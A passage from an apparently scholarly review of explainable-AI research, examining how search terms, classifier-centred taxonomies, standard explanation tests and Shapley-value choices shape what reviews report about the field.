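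Search terms can also create patterns in a keyword map that researchers then interpret as findings about the field. For *Security and Privacy in Explainable AI*, Matos, Lousã and Morais (2025) mapped keywords from 8,099 records in The Lens, a free database, that matched both an XAI term and a term such as "security" or "privacy". One of the main clusters was medical imaging, including terms such as breast cancer and MRI, while security and privacy were at the edge of the map. Matos and colleagues conclude that these topics are still peripheral to XAI research. Another explanation is that many medical papers matched the search because they mention patient privacy in passing. The team checked a sample of records for language but did not check by hand whether the papers were about security or privacy, so the map does not show which explanation is right.

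*A Bibliometric Analysis of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Shrinivasa, Swamy and colleagues, 2026) maps XAI as a whole using 1,521 records from OpenAlex, an open database. It cites two other general maps, based on 4,781 records from Scopus and 13,961 from Web of Science, so the apparent size of the field varies about ninefold with the database, search and filters. Its own sample looks unusual because the first search returned exactly 3,000 documents, which suggests a download limit, and the papers kept average 123 citations each, which suggests that the search listed highly cited papers first.

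Half of the ten most cited papers on their list are surveys or overviews, and only three introduce explanation methods: LIME, its successor Anchors, and Grad-CAM++ (a later version of Grad-CAM). SHAP and the original Grad-CAM are missing, although both are among the four computer-science works cited most by the computer-science XAI papers in Jacovi's collection. Citation rankings of this kind are therefore a poor guide even to the best-known methods.

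### 617 papers labelled by a language model

A language model can answer questions about a paper that its keywords don't answer. Researchers first used one for a modest task, assigning topic keywords. For a revised version of *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, GPT-4 assigned keywords to the works that the studies cited and to later works that cited the studies. The researchers then looked over the keywords to see whether they made sense.

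Moshkovitz and colleagues, in *Position*, used a language model for more of the review. They took papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three leading general machine-learning conferences, and kept those with "explainable", "explainability", "interpretable" or "interpretability" in the abstract. They then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to select the papers that mainly claimed to study the explainability of machine-learning models, and to answer the same 20 yes-or-no questions about each of the 617 selected.

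The questions cover what a paper claims, because the team did not trust a language model to judge whether the claims hold. By this measure, 77% of the papers propose a new method, 56% test the faithfulness of explanations, 17% propose a new evaluation metric, 11% include a user study, and 11% formally define explainability. About half claim to study models that are interpretable by construction, and a quarter claim to study post-hoc explanations of black boxes, though these two shares seem to be based on a larger set of papers than the rest.

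The table below gives the results for data and type of explanation, including those from two conferences the team added as a check, CVPR (computer vision) and ACL (language). The published tables don't give the numbers of papers, so the numbers here are the whole numbers that reproduce the printed fractions. For the three main conferences, they add up to 614, close to the stated total of 617.

| Conference | Papers | Vision | Language | Concept-based | Mechanistic | Feature attribution |
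|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2023 | 114 | 58% | 23% | 32% | 18% | 18% |
| ICML 2023 | 38 | 45% | 11% | 34% | 8% | 24% |
| ICLR 2024 | 92 | 38% | 32% | 28% | 20% | 15% |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 126 | 44% | 23% | 33% | 23% | 11% |
| ICML 2024 | 81 | 47% | 32% | 26% | 17% | 25% |
| ICLR 2025 | 163 | 44% | 34% | 34% | 30% | 15% |
| Published average | | 46% | 26% | 31% | 19% | 18% |
| All six pooled | 614 | 46% | 28% | 31% | 22% | 17% |
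| CVPR 2025 | 26 | 100% | 0% | 42% | 8% | 23% |
| ACL 2025 | 56 | 13% | 77% | 25% | 27% | 9% |

Concept-based explanations describe a model in terms of ideas people recognise, such as stripes or politeness. They overlap with mechanistic interpretability because sparse autoencoders, a popular technique, belong to both. The two columns therefore cannot simply be added.

The published averages treat each conference equally, so ICML 2023, with 38 papers, has as much weight as ICLR 2025, with 163. Pooling the papers hardly changes the shares for vision and concept-based work, but it widens mechanistic interpretability's lead over feature attribution from one point to five, because the largest conference has the most mechanistic papers.

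The share of papers with a new method stays between 75% and 80%, which fits Moshkovitz and colleagues' description of the overall trends as "remarkably stable across conferences". Topics vary more, with language ranging from 11% to 34% and mechanistic interpretability from 8% to 30%. Some of that variation reflects growth over time. Between the earlier and later editions of each conference, mechanistic papers rose from 17% to 25% of the total, more than chance would readily produce. Language rose from 24% to 30% and vision fell from 48% to 44%, but changes of that size could be due to chance.

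Speech is almost absent, with a published average of 0.7%. The fractions correspond to three papers out of 614, with none at CVPR or ACL. *Position* presents this as the share of "speech or audio-related applications", but its question to the language model mentions only speech recognition, so a paper that explained a classifier of heart sounds or music could have received a "no". None of the five conferences specialises in speech. The figure therefore shows that speech recognition is rare in XAI papers at general machine-learning conferences, but does not show how common it is elsewhere.

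The wording also affects the balance between vision and language. The model was instructed to count vision-language models, which process both pictures and text, as vision and not as language. Research on a system that answers questions about photographs therefore adds to the 46% for vision and not to the 26% for language. The instructions also included no question about tables, time series or graphs. Vision, language and speech together cover at most 74% of the pooled papers, and less if any paper counted under more than one heading. At least a quarter of the papers therefore demonstrated applications in other areas or in none, and the count does not show which.

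Feature attribution has become less common since the conference review by Nauta and colleagues, where it accounted for the three most common forms of explanation. In the newer count, fewer than one paper in five is mainly about feature attribution or heatmaps. Feature attribution was still the most common class of method among the practitioners Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed. Part of the drop comes from classifying papers by what they are "primarily about", whereas Nauta and colleagues recorded every form of explanation a method produced. This difference is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because concept-based papers outnumber those on feature attribution in all six editions.

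The CVPR and ACL results rest on fewer papers than they appear to. The team reports analysing 79 papers from CVPR and 108 from ACL, but the fractions printed for every question after the first two match totals of 26 and 56. With those totals, the 8% for mechanistic interpretability at CVPR is two papers. ACL's higher share of 27% is plausible, since much mechanistic work concerns language models, but the samples are too small to establish the size of the difference.

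### How accurate the language model's answers were

To check the labels, Moshkovitz and colleagues drew 25 random pairs of a paper and a question, answered the questions themselves and compared their answers with the model's. They agreed on 22, or 88%. With so few items, the true rate of agreement could be well above or below that. A standard way to calculate the range is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

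Here p is the observed agreement (0.88), n is the number of items (25), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from 0.70 to 0.96, so the model may have been wrong on anywhere from 4% to 30% of answers.

Agreement of 88% is also weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the questions have one answer that is much more common than the other. Very few papers concern speech recognition, for example, so always answering "no" would almost always be right. If the published shares are about correct, giving the more common answer to each of the 20 questions, without reading any papers, would be right 78% of the time. That figure lies inside the interval, so the check alone cannot rule out that the model did no better. The 25 pairs are also spread over 20 questions, which leaves too few per question to assess the accuracy of any particular percentage.

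Errors would matter more for some results than for others. Suppose the model gave the wrong answer at the same rate e whether the right answer was yes or no. Then:

true share = (observed share − e) / (1 − 2e)

Correcting for an error rate e of 12% would lower vision from 46% to 45%, language from 26% to 18%, and mechanistic interpretability from 19% to 9%. False positives inflate small categories because there are so many papers outside them to mislabel. The error rate cannot be the same for every question, since a 12% rate of false positives would have put dozens of papers under speech, where the model found three. Any plausible correction would leave vision ahead of language, but it might change the order of mechanistic interpretability and feature attribution.

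A larger check would take little work. Checking two hundred pairs would narrow the interval to about 83–92% if agreement stayed at 88%, and checking fifty papers for each of the most important questions would show where the errors are. The language model at least applied the same written questions to every paper, so another team can repeat the count with a different model and see which answers change.

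### Two searches, two fields

The Scopus map and the conference count have little in common beyond covering overlapping years and calling their subject explainable AI.

| | Scopus map (Aria and colleagues) | Conference count (*Position*) |
|---|---|---|
| Search words | "Explainable artificial intelligence", "explainable AI" or "XAI" | "Explainable", "explainability", "interpretable" or "interpretability" |
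| Where they must appear | Title | Abstract |
| Venues | English-language journals | NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR |
| Years | 2017–2025 | 2023–2025 |
| Papers analysed | 3,488 | 617 |
| Language | One theme, 6% of articles | 26% of papers |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Not a leading keyword of any theme | 19% of papers |
| Tree ensembles | Leading keywords of two themes, 15% of articles | At most 16%, the share on models other than neural networks |

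The percentages are not strictly comparable, because each journal article is counted under one theme at most, while a conference paper can be counted under several questions. An article about text may be counted under another theme, so 6% is a minimum. Even so, the journal articles mostly apply established explanation methods to predictions in medicine, engineering and security, while most of the conference papers propose new methods, and many of them study the internal workings of neural networks.

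Both the words and the venues differ, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributes, but other evidence shows that each has an effect. Moshkovitz and colleagues used the same words and questions at every conference, yet the share of papers on language was 0% at CVPR and 77% at ACL. Alonso and colleagues used the same database as Aria and colleagues but searched for "interpretab" and similar stems. More than a quarter of their results concerned fuzzy logic, which is not a leading keyword in any of the 29 themes of the later map. The years differ there too, and fuzzy logic may have declined. But the word "interpretability" led to fuzzy rules in a 2017 search and leads to the internals of language models in 2024 conference abstracts, so a search with fixed wording does not necessarily follow the same research over time.

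Nobody seems to have tested the narrow title search on the conferences and the broad abstract search on the journals. Until someone does, writers can cite the 6% share among journal articles to argue that XAI neglects language, or the share of more than a quarter among recent papers at the leading machine-learning conferences to argue the opposite.

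## Definitions, categories and tests built around a single prediction

A review's findings depend on the categories it sorts papers into, as well as on the venues and search terms it uses to find them. Many of the categories reviews use come from a 2018 survey that defined the model being explained as a classifier. The best-known tests of explanations also suit classifiers, because most of them require a model that returns a score for a label.

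### Definitions that start from a classifier

In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018), Guidotti and colleagues describe the model to be explained as a function:

b: Xᵐ → Y

Here Xᵐ is the space of inputs with m features, and Y is the set of possible outputs. The survey calls b a predictor, "also named model or classifier". Y has one dimension and contains labels, which can be true-or-false values, whole numbers or strings of characters. The survey treats strings as names of classes, although a string could in principle be a whole paragraph. Its list of outputs doesn't include real numbers, so on a strict reading the definition excludes even a model that predicts house prices.

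The survey then divides the field into four problems: imitating a whole model with a readable one, explaining one output, inspecting some property of a model, and building a readable model from the start. Guidotti and colleagues state that all four are special cases of classification. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) narrows the second problem to binary decisions on tabular data. Given a black box b and a case x, the task is to explain the decision b(x) = y, such as the refusal of a loan. The proposed solution is a readable predictor c = ζ(b, x), where ζ is any process that builds an imitation of b that is accurate near x.

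Nauta and colleagues define an explanation much more broadly, in a way that would cover a program that writes text, but their notation is closer to the older survey's. They write f for a "predictive" model, f(x) for its prediction on an input x, and e for the explanation method. A local explanation is then e(f(x)), and a global one is e(f). Explaining a single prediction is therefore one of two cases in their scheme, though most of the papers they reviewed address that case.

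Taken literally, e(f(x)) gives the explanation method only the model's output, which is not enough to explain a prediction. Two networks can label the same X-ray "pneumonia" for different reasons, one because of a shadow in the lung and the other because of a metal token in the corner, and a method given only the label could not tell them apart. The form ζ(b, x) avoids this by including both the model and the input. Actual methods also use both, so e(f(x)) is best read as shorthand.

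Nauta and colleagues also adopted the four problems from the 2018 survey and extended its list of explanation forms. They added task labels for regression and control, and data labels for graphs, time series, video and user–item matrices. Neither generation nor audio has its own label, so the data in a paper on explaining a speech recogniser would be labelled "other". Image generators do appear in the scheme as tools, because researchers often use them for representation synthesis, a form of explanation that consists of artificial images showing what a network has learned to respond to.

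*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) reorganises the 2018 survey by data type, with a section each on tables, images and text, which it calls the "three principal data types recognized in the literature". It cites the 2018 survey for this, which three of its own authors had helped to write. The 2018 authors wrote that they knew of no work on explaining models for any other data. The 2021 survey therefore adds little independent evidence that these three types deserve the most attention. It also concentrates on methods from 2018 onwards that have usable, widely adopted software, which makes it a practical guide but favours kinds of data that already have tools.

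This survey mostly treats text as a model's input. Its overview of explanation forms includes examples for each type of data, and in all of them the model predicts a class: an income above or below 50k, a picture of a zebra, a digit read as 3 or 8, a film review marked positive or negative. The definitions of two forms also depend on classes. Prototypes are examples that characterise a class, and counterfactuals are similar inputs for which the model predicts a different class. So although the survey gives a third of its structure to language, it does not discuss how to explain a model that generates text.

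### Forty reviews merged into grids

Van Mourik and colleagues combined 40 systematic reviews into a set of grids meant to show which areas of XAI remain unexplored. The rows are twelve forms of explanation, such as heatmaps, rules and counterfactuals. The columns are the values of seven properties, including the task, the type of input and the kind of model. If a review mentioned that a combination had been researched, the team put that review's reference number in the cell. If none did, they marked the cell "O" for open, or "X" if they considered the combination unfeasible. Numerical heatmaps, for example, received an "X" because a heatmap is visual by definition.

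The grids have columns for only two tasks, classification and regression, on the grounds that these are "by far the most popular". That judgement comes from a general survey of machine learning, so it does not show which tasks XAI researchers had worked on. Van Mourik and colleagues treat segmentation, which assigns a label to every pixel of an image, as an extension of classification. They mention speech processing as an application of machine learning, but audio isn't one of their input types.

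The team found 14 open cells:

| Property | Open cells | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of model | 8 | Tree ensembles with heatmaps, feature plots or representation visualisation; support vector machines with feature plots, written explanations, representation synthesis or representation visualisation; methods for any model with representation synthesis |
| Type of input | 3 | Methods for any data with feature plots or written explanations; text with representation synthesis |
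| Data type of the explanation | 3 | Textual versions of prototypes, representation synthesis and representation visualisation |
| Task | 0 | None |

Feature plots chart how features relate to one another or to the output, and representation visualisation charts a model's internal values. The article gives the number of open cells for input as three in one place and four in another, but only three is consistent with the total of 14.

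An open cell thus means that two items on the team's lists had not yet appeared together in the reviews. Four of the 14 open cells concern support vector machines, which van Mourik and colleagues say are declining in use. Generation cannot be an open cell because it has no column. All 24 cells for tasks are full, so a reader who used the grids as the "future research road map" promised in the abstract would find no gaps in the research on tasks.

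A cell that records only yes or no also doesn't show how much research there is, since a single mention fills it just as two hundred papers would. Classification was the task in 63% of the conference papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed, yet its column looks the same as the regression column. Van Mourik and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend counting the research behind each cell. They also warn that an open cell may only reflect a gap in the reviews. While their article was under review, they found a study that combined heatmaps with tree ensembles, one of their 14 open combinations.

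Some of the references in the cells also seem to be wrong. Eleven of the 24 task cells cite what the text describes as a systematic review from 2022, but the entry in the reference list is the European Commission's proposal for a law on AI. The authors probably meant another source, perhaps the review by Islam and colleagues, which matches the description. Four cells for feature importance cite a review that the appendix lists as irrelevant. These errors make the answers hard to check, though they probably don't change many of them. Feature importance for neural networks, for example, has certainly been studied.

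The grids also depend more on earlier work than one would expect from 40 reviews. The rows come from the list of explanation forms by Nauta and colleagues, and the team filled the last gaps from the same group's public collection of papers. In the grid for tasks and kinds of model, 16 of the 64 filled cells cite that collection. The source for heatmaps of regression models is a paper on automatically generating medical reports from chest X-rays, so generation did occur in the team's sources even though the grid has no place for it.

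### What three standard tests assume

An explanation can be convincing but wrong, so researchers need ways to check it. Nauta and colleagues distinguish twelve properties of a good explanation. Two of these, correctness (their term for faithfulness) and coherence (agreement with what people know or expect), are easily confused. For the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them, a heatmap that highlights the snow is correct but not coherent.

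**Deletion** is a test of correctness. It removes the parts of the input that an explanation ranks as most important and measures the effect on the model:

1. Run the model on the full input and record its score for the label.
2. Remove the part with the highest attribution, for example by greying out a patch of the image, and run the model again.
3. Continue in order of attribution until nothing is left.
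4. Compare the resulting curve with one for parts removed in random order.

Suppose a network gives an X-ray a pneumonia score of 0.90 and the image has four patches. Removing them in the order given by a heatmap lowers the score to 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. Removing them in a random order lowers it to 0.80, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. One common summary is the area under the curve:

A = (1/n) × Σ (pₖ₋₁ + pₖ)/2, summed over k = 1 to n

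Here pₖ is the score after k removals and n is the number of patches. The area is 0.30 for the heatmap's order and 0.55 for the random one. A smaller area is better because it means the heatmap identified the patches that mattered. Bodria and colleagues also describe the reverse test, insertion, which starts with an empty input and adds the parts back.

Deletion tests assume that the model can still process an input normally after part of it is removed. An X-ray with grey squares is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the picture looks strange. Some researchers retrain the model on altered pictures, but then they are no longer testing the original model. Others use an image generator to fill the holes with plausible content. Also, if two patches show the same sign of disease, removing one may not change the score, even though the model uses both.

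The deletion test needs the model to output a number that can fall. Classifiers provide one, usually through softmax, a formula that turns a network's raw scores for the labels into probabilities that add up to 1. Nauta and colleagues note that judging an explanation by the steepness of the curve or the area under it assumes that a few features have most of the importance. This is typical of softmax scores but may not hold for other outputs, so they recommend comparing the curve with a baseline, such as removing features in random order. Deletion can be extended to a model that sets credit limits, since a limit is also a number, but removing a feature might raise or lower the limit, so the tester has to decide how to count each change.

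**The pointing game** compares heatmaps with boxes people have drawn around objects in photographs. A heatmap for "dog" scores a hit if its highest point is inside the dog's box, and the final score is the share of images with a hit. A stricter alternative is intersection over union, which divides the area shared by the highlighted region and the box by the total area the two cover.

Both measures need an input with a spatial layout and an output that names something visible in it. A loan application has no region to box, and "high risk" is not an object. Even for photographs, a hit can be easy to get. If the box fills 40% of the picture, a random point lands in it 40% of the time, and always choosing the centre often does better because photographers tend to centre their subjects. The more serious limitation is that the boxes show where people think the evidence should be, so a faithful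 heatmap of the wolf classifier would point to the snow and be scored as a miss. Nauta and colleagues therefore class comparisons with boxes as tests of coherence, and recommend evaluating correctness separately.

**The parameter-randomisation check**, which Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018, tests whether an explanation depends on what the model has learned. The tester replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, produces the explanation again and measures how much it changed. If a heatmap looks much the same, it cannot have reflected what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues showed that some heatmaps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture. A viewer who sees a bird's outline may take it as evidence that the network recognised the bird.

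Failing this check is strong evidence against an explanation, but passing it proves little, because a wrong explanation can also change when the weights are randomised. The check requires access to the weights and a way to measure how similar two explanations are. It is less tied to classification than the other two tests, but it is easy to apply to classifiers, because a randomised classifier still gives a score for a label such as "pneumonia" and the tester can compare explanations of that label before and after randomisation.

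Two related checks depend more directly on labels. One is to retrain the model on data with shuffled labels and check that the explanations change. The other is to check that explanations for different labels differ. The nearly identical heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" in Rudin's example would fail this second check, which Nauta and colleagues found researchers had applied only to heatmaps.

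### How often researchers test their explanations

Of the 312 papers in the review that introduced a new method, 33% supported it only with examples that looked reasonable, 58% included a quantitative test, and 22% had a user study. The share with quantitative tests rose slightly over the period, while the share with examples alone fell. At the more application-oriented conferences, roughly half the papers relied on examples alone, compared with 20% to 30% at the more theoretical ones.

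The 58% overstates how many papers tested faithfulness. Seventy-three papers, or about 40% of those with a quantitative test, measured only one of the twelve properties, most often coherence. A paper could therefore count toward the 58% because its heatmaps overlapped with boxes drawn by people, without any evidence that the heatmaps reflected what the network was doing. But some of the papers without a quantitative test offered mathematical proofs, or argued that their model was readable by design and needed no test.

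In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) catalogued tests that measure explanation quality without human participants. They screened 866 papers in full, kept 362 that introduced a new test or a new variant of one, and sorted the tests into 41 groups. They excluded papers that only used an existing test, so the catalogue cannot be used to update the 33% and 58% figures. It does give a much fuller picture of the tests available by January 2025, when the team last searched the databases.

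The largest group of tests, with 119 sources, compares an explanation with a known or annotated answer, as the pointing game does. The second largest, with 75, removes or alters features in the order that the explanation ranks them, as in deletion. Together, these groups account for 194 of the 548 links between groups and sources, or 35%. Parameter randomisation has only five sources, but it may still be widely used, because a test that everyone adopts unchanged would also have few sources.

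The catalogue also shows how unevenly the tests cover different forms of explanation:

| Form of explanation | Groups of tests with published use | Including those judged adaptable |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 25 | 25 |
| Examples, such as counterfactuals and prototypes | 15 | 25 |
| Readable imitations of the model | 11 | 21 |
| Concepts | 6 | 22 |
| Written explanations | 2 | 17 |

The right-hand column depends on Dembinsky and colleagues' judgement that a test could be transferred, and they found no published example of such a transfer in the sources they reviewed. Researchers therefore had 25 groups of established tests for a new heatmap method, but two for a method that explains a model in sentences. Dembinsky and colleagues excluded templates that only put attribution scores into words, because they recommend testing the scores themselves.

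The team writes that most existing explanation methods were developed for models that choose labels or predict values, but argues that its tests measure properties of explanations and can "in principle" be applied to generative models too. Some tests would need changes, such as replacing accuracy with the probability that a model assigned to a text. The claim is plausible for the simplest tests, because measuring an explanation's length or the time it takes to compute doesn't require a label. It is less convincing for the two largest groups of tests, which need an agreed right answer or an output whose change someone can measure.

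The catalogue does not sort tests by the task or data on which researchers tried them, so it does not settle the matter. DFKI's *Categorization Scheme*, the web version published by the German research centre where the team works, explains that the team saw no need for such a category because nearly all the tests are independent of the model and the data format. That may be true of how the tests are defined, but without the category, nobody can use the catalogue to find out which tests have worked on audio or on a text generator.

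### Whether the categories affect the research

Labels might only record what researchers had already done. Guidotti and colleagues looked for work on data other than images, text and tables and reported finding none, and Nauta and colleagues added labels for regression, control, graphs and video to cover the papers in their sample. If so, a separate label for generation would have been pointless until there were enough papers to put under it.

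The history only partly supports this. Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM on image-captioning networks in 2016, two years before the survey that defined the explained model as a classifier, so that definition was narrower than the existing research. Van Mourik and colleagues' grids were also narrower than the research. They limited the grids to two tasks because those tasks were popular in machine learning generally, before they examined which tasks the XAI reviews covered.

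Another defence of the usual categories is that methods for explaining classifiers can be adapted to other tasks. Schwalbe and Finzel explain that a question such as "Why this class?" can become "Why this class in this part of the image, or at this moment?", which extends a method to object detection, segmentation and data that change over time. Their example is RISE, which explains image classifiers by repeatedly dimming random parts of a picture and recording how the score for a class changes. The most important parts are those whose dimming lowers the score most. An object detector returns a box as well as class scores, so a later version, D-RISE, measures how much the detector's whole prediction changes.

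The extension worked because a detection is still a short list of numbers, and the distance between two such lists is easy to calculate. Schwalbe and Finzel point out that many methods for classifiers need a continuous score instead of just the chosen label, so they can also work for regression. Other methods can't, such as inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from positive and negative examples and needs yes-or-no outputs. Schwalbe and Finzel's list of typical tasks includes clustering, detection and segmentation as well as classification and regression, but not generation, and their input types include audio and point clouds (sets of points that describe a shape in space). Their argument shows that the methods apply more widely than the high share of papers on classifiers suggests, but it doesn't show that the methods can explain a generated paragraph or piece of music.

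The 2018 survey influenced later categories. Nauta and colleagues say they took their four problems from it, Bodria and colleagues say they rewrote its taxonomy, and van Mourik and colleagues say they based their model types on it and their forms of explanation on the list by Nauta and colleagues. The tests' procedures also show that deletion needs a measurable output and that the pointing game needs a labelled object.

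None of these works shows that categories or tests led researchers to choose classifiers. The inference is reasonable, because someone explaining an image classifier can use existing datasets and tests, while someone explaining a music generator may have to invent a test before reporting any results. But classifiers were also among the main successes of deep learning in the 2010s, and that success alone could have led to both the research and the tests.

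Nauta and colleagues recorded each paper's task and how it tested its explanations, so the records behind their conference review could provide a first check on whether a lack of tests held back work on other tasks. If it did, papers labelled "other" should have relied on examples alone more often than papers on classifiers. The review does not report that comparison, and its public labels cover the task but not the tests, so anyone outside the team would have to go back to the papers. Better evidence would come from checking whether the number of papers on a task grew faster after it gained a standard test at a known date.

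## Why the usual methods change when the output is not one score

Feature attribution divides a number among the parts of an input. For a classifier, that number is the score for a label. A price forecast is also a single number, but it has no obvious point of comparison, so the researcher has to choose one. When the output is a day-long demand curve, a paragraph or a picture, the researcher also has to choose what to explain. SHAP, which is based on the Shapley value, depends on both choices.

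### The Shapley value of income and debt

Suppose a bank's model uses only income and debt to score how likely an applicant is to repay. For one applicant the score is 0.2 if the model knows neither fact, 0.5 if it knows only the income, 0.3 if it knows only the debt, and 0.8 if it knows both. The Shapley value of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over every set S that leaves out i

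Here n is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the score when the model knows only those features. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Two features have two orders, so each order counts for half:

| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
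| Debt, then income | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The two values add up to 0.6, the whole rise from 0.2 to 0.8. Removing each feature from the full record instead would give income 0.5 and debt 0.3, a total of 0.8. This total is too high because both features get full credit for the 0.2 they add only in combination.

*Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) lists the four conditions that, together, only this rule satisfies. The shares must add up to the total, features with identical effects must get identical shares, and a feature that never changes the score must get zero. The fourth condition, additivity, requires each feature's share of the sum of two scores to equal the sum of its shares of each score.

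Calculating Shapley values requires one number to explain, features that can be removed separately, and a way to represent a removed feature, since a model built for income and debt cannot run on income alone. Other explanation methods have the same requirements. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) classifies 26 methods, including SHAP and LIME, by how they remove features, which model behaviour they explain and how they summarise each feature's influence.

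### Choices inside an ordinary loan score

The score of 0.5 for "income only" is an average over stand-in values for the missing debt. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of choosing these values. The interventional method draws debts from all applicants, while the observational method draws them only from applicants with the same income. If people with this income tend to owe little, the observational average might be 0.65 instead of 0.5. With the other three scores unchanged, income's share would rise to 0.475 and debt's would fall to 0.125, for the same applicant and the same model.

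Each method has a known fault. Drawing debts regardless of income can create applicants who could not exist, and the model's scores for them may mean little. Restricting the draw to debts that fit the income can assign importance to features the model does not use. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Observational Shapley values assigned importance to body mass index, which was not an input, because it is correlated with the inputs.

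The researchers conclude that the choice between interventional and observational rankings depends on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant needs to know what the model relied on. When the researchers set applicants' features to their average values, starting with the most important, the predicted risk of default fell much faster using the interventional ranking. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response wants to understand the biology more than the model. In a simulated version of that problem, the observational ranking identified more of the 40 genes that determined the response.

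Some features cannot be changed independently. Credit records list a borrower's card limit, balance and utilisation, which is the balance divided by the limit. Changing only one of these produces a record that no borrower could have, so *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) treats the three as a single block. This makes the explanation less specific, because a large share for the block does not show whether the balance is too high or the limit too low.

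Even a classifier's score can be expressed as either a probability p or the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and averaging gives different results on the two scales. In an example from Sudjianto and Burakov, the log odds are equally likely to be 0 or 4. Their average is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88. Averaging the probabilities (0.50 and 0.98) gives 0.74, or log odds of 1.05.

A single number can also hide effects that cancel. *Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that outputs 1 if exactly one of two features is present and 0 otherwise. Adding either feature first raises the output by 1, and adding it second lowers the output by 1. These changes average to a Shapley value of zero for both features, although each feature changes the output every time. The paper's alternative keeps the full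 distribution of changes, so it can give, for example, the probability that a feature flips the prediction from one label to another.

### Regression needs a reference value

A classifier's output can be explained by comparison with the threshold at which its label would change, but a predicted price has no natural point of comparison. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) argues that the person who wants the explanation should supply a reference value, for example by asking why an item is worth $1,200 when it usually sells for $1,000.

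The paper illustrates this with an auction in which one bidder offers 1,100, another offers 900, and the price is the higher bid. Measured from zero, the Shapley values are 650 and 450, because either bidder alone would have pushed the price far above zero. But if the seller values the item at 1,000 and will not accept less, the seller wants to know who produced the extra 100, and only the first bidder did.

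Subtracting 1,000 from every price would not produce that answer, because the Shapley formula uses only differences between scores, which the subtraction leaves unchanged. Letzgus and colleagues discuss two remedies for removal-based methods such as SHAP. Researchers can fill in absent features from an input whose predicted value is exactly 1,000, but there may be many such inputs, and they can lead to different explanations. Alternatively, researchers can count every price below the reference as a gain of zero, which gives the two bidders 100 and 0. The second remedy works only if the reference lies between zero and the prediction.

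Asking only whether the price P exceeded 1,000 turns the problem into classification and loses the amounts. P and P²/1,000 reach 1,000 at the same point, so they give the same yes-or-no answer. But at a price of 1,100, P²/1,000 is 1,210, and an explanation based on it would divide a gain of 210 instead of 100. Explaining the price itself keeps the shares in units of money, which a seller can use directly.

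The comparison can also be with a group instead of a value. *Do not explain without context* (Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues, 2021) explains a model's valuation of a goalkeeper whose reflexes were rated 82. The rating raised his predicted value substantially when he was compared with all footballers. It raised the value less when he was compared with other goalkeepers, and lowered it when he was compared with the most valuable goalkeepers. All three results are correct, but the last is the most useful to a goalkeeper who wants to know what to improve.

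Classifiers raise the same issue, but the usual default makes it easy to overlook. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated a credit applicant who had recently missed payments and was using 53% of the available credit. When they compared the applicant with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, the missed payments were the main reason for the low score. When they used people who had narrowly passed but had more similar payment histories, the main reason was how much credit the applicant was using. SHAP's usual reference is the average prediction, and *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that there may be no possible case with that prediction.

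The sign of a feature's share also means something different in regression. In classification, a negative share is evidence against the label, but in regression it may bring the prediction down to the right value. *BEExAI* (2024), a benchmark for explanation methods, therefore ranks features in regression by the absolute size of their shares.

### Time series and their neighbouring values

In a time series, separating the features is harder. A patient's heart rate at 10:01 is usually close to the rate at 10:00. Suppose a model's score rises from 0.2 to 0.8 when the model is given either reading, and adding the other changes nothing. Removing one reading at a time would give both an importance of zero. Their Shapley values would be 0.3 each, but if the monitor had taken twelve readings and any one of them was enough to raise the score to 0.8, each would get 0.05. So the importance of a single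 moment depends partly on how often the device takes a reading.

One response is to group adjacent time steps before masking them, as *Unifying Prediction and Explanation in Time-Series Transformers via Shapley-based Pretraining* (2025) does. The researcher then has to choose how long the groups are. Long groups reduce the duplication but can blur a brief event.

Masking also creates unrealistic inputs, as greying out patches of an X-ray does. If missing readings are set to zero, a one-minute gap in heart-rate data looks like a cardiac arrest. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) treats this as a major weakness of methods that alter the input, and measures how much altered series differ from real ones. One measure estimates how common series like the altered one are in the original data. A very low value means the explanation may be unreliable.

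The output can also be a series of values over time. *A Hilbert-Valued Functional Decomposition Framework for Explaining Time-Dependent Outputs* (Langbein, Koenen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts an intensive-care patient's blood lactate over 24 hours. One feature controls the recovery trend, another a shock at hour 10, and a third a deterioration at hour 18. A researcher can explain the prediction at one hour, plot each feature's influence over the day, or reduce each feature's curve to a single total.

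The researcher must also decide whether influence at one hour should count towards other hours. In the framework of Langbein and colleagues, a function called a kernel, K(t, s), sets how much a feature's influence φ(s) at hour s counts at hour t:

influence at hour t = ∫ K(t, s) φ(s) ds

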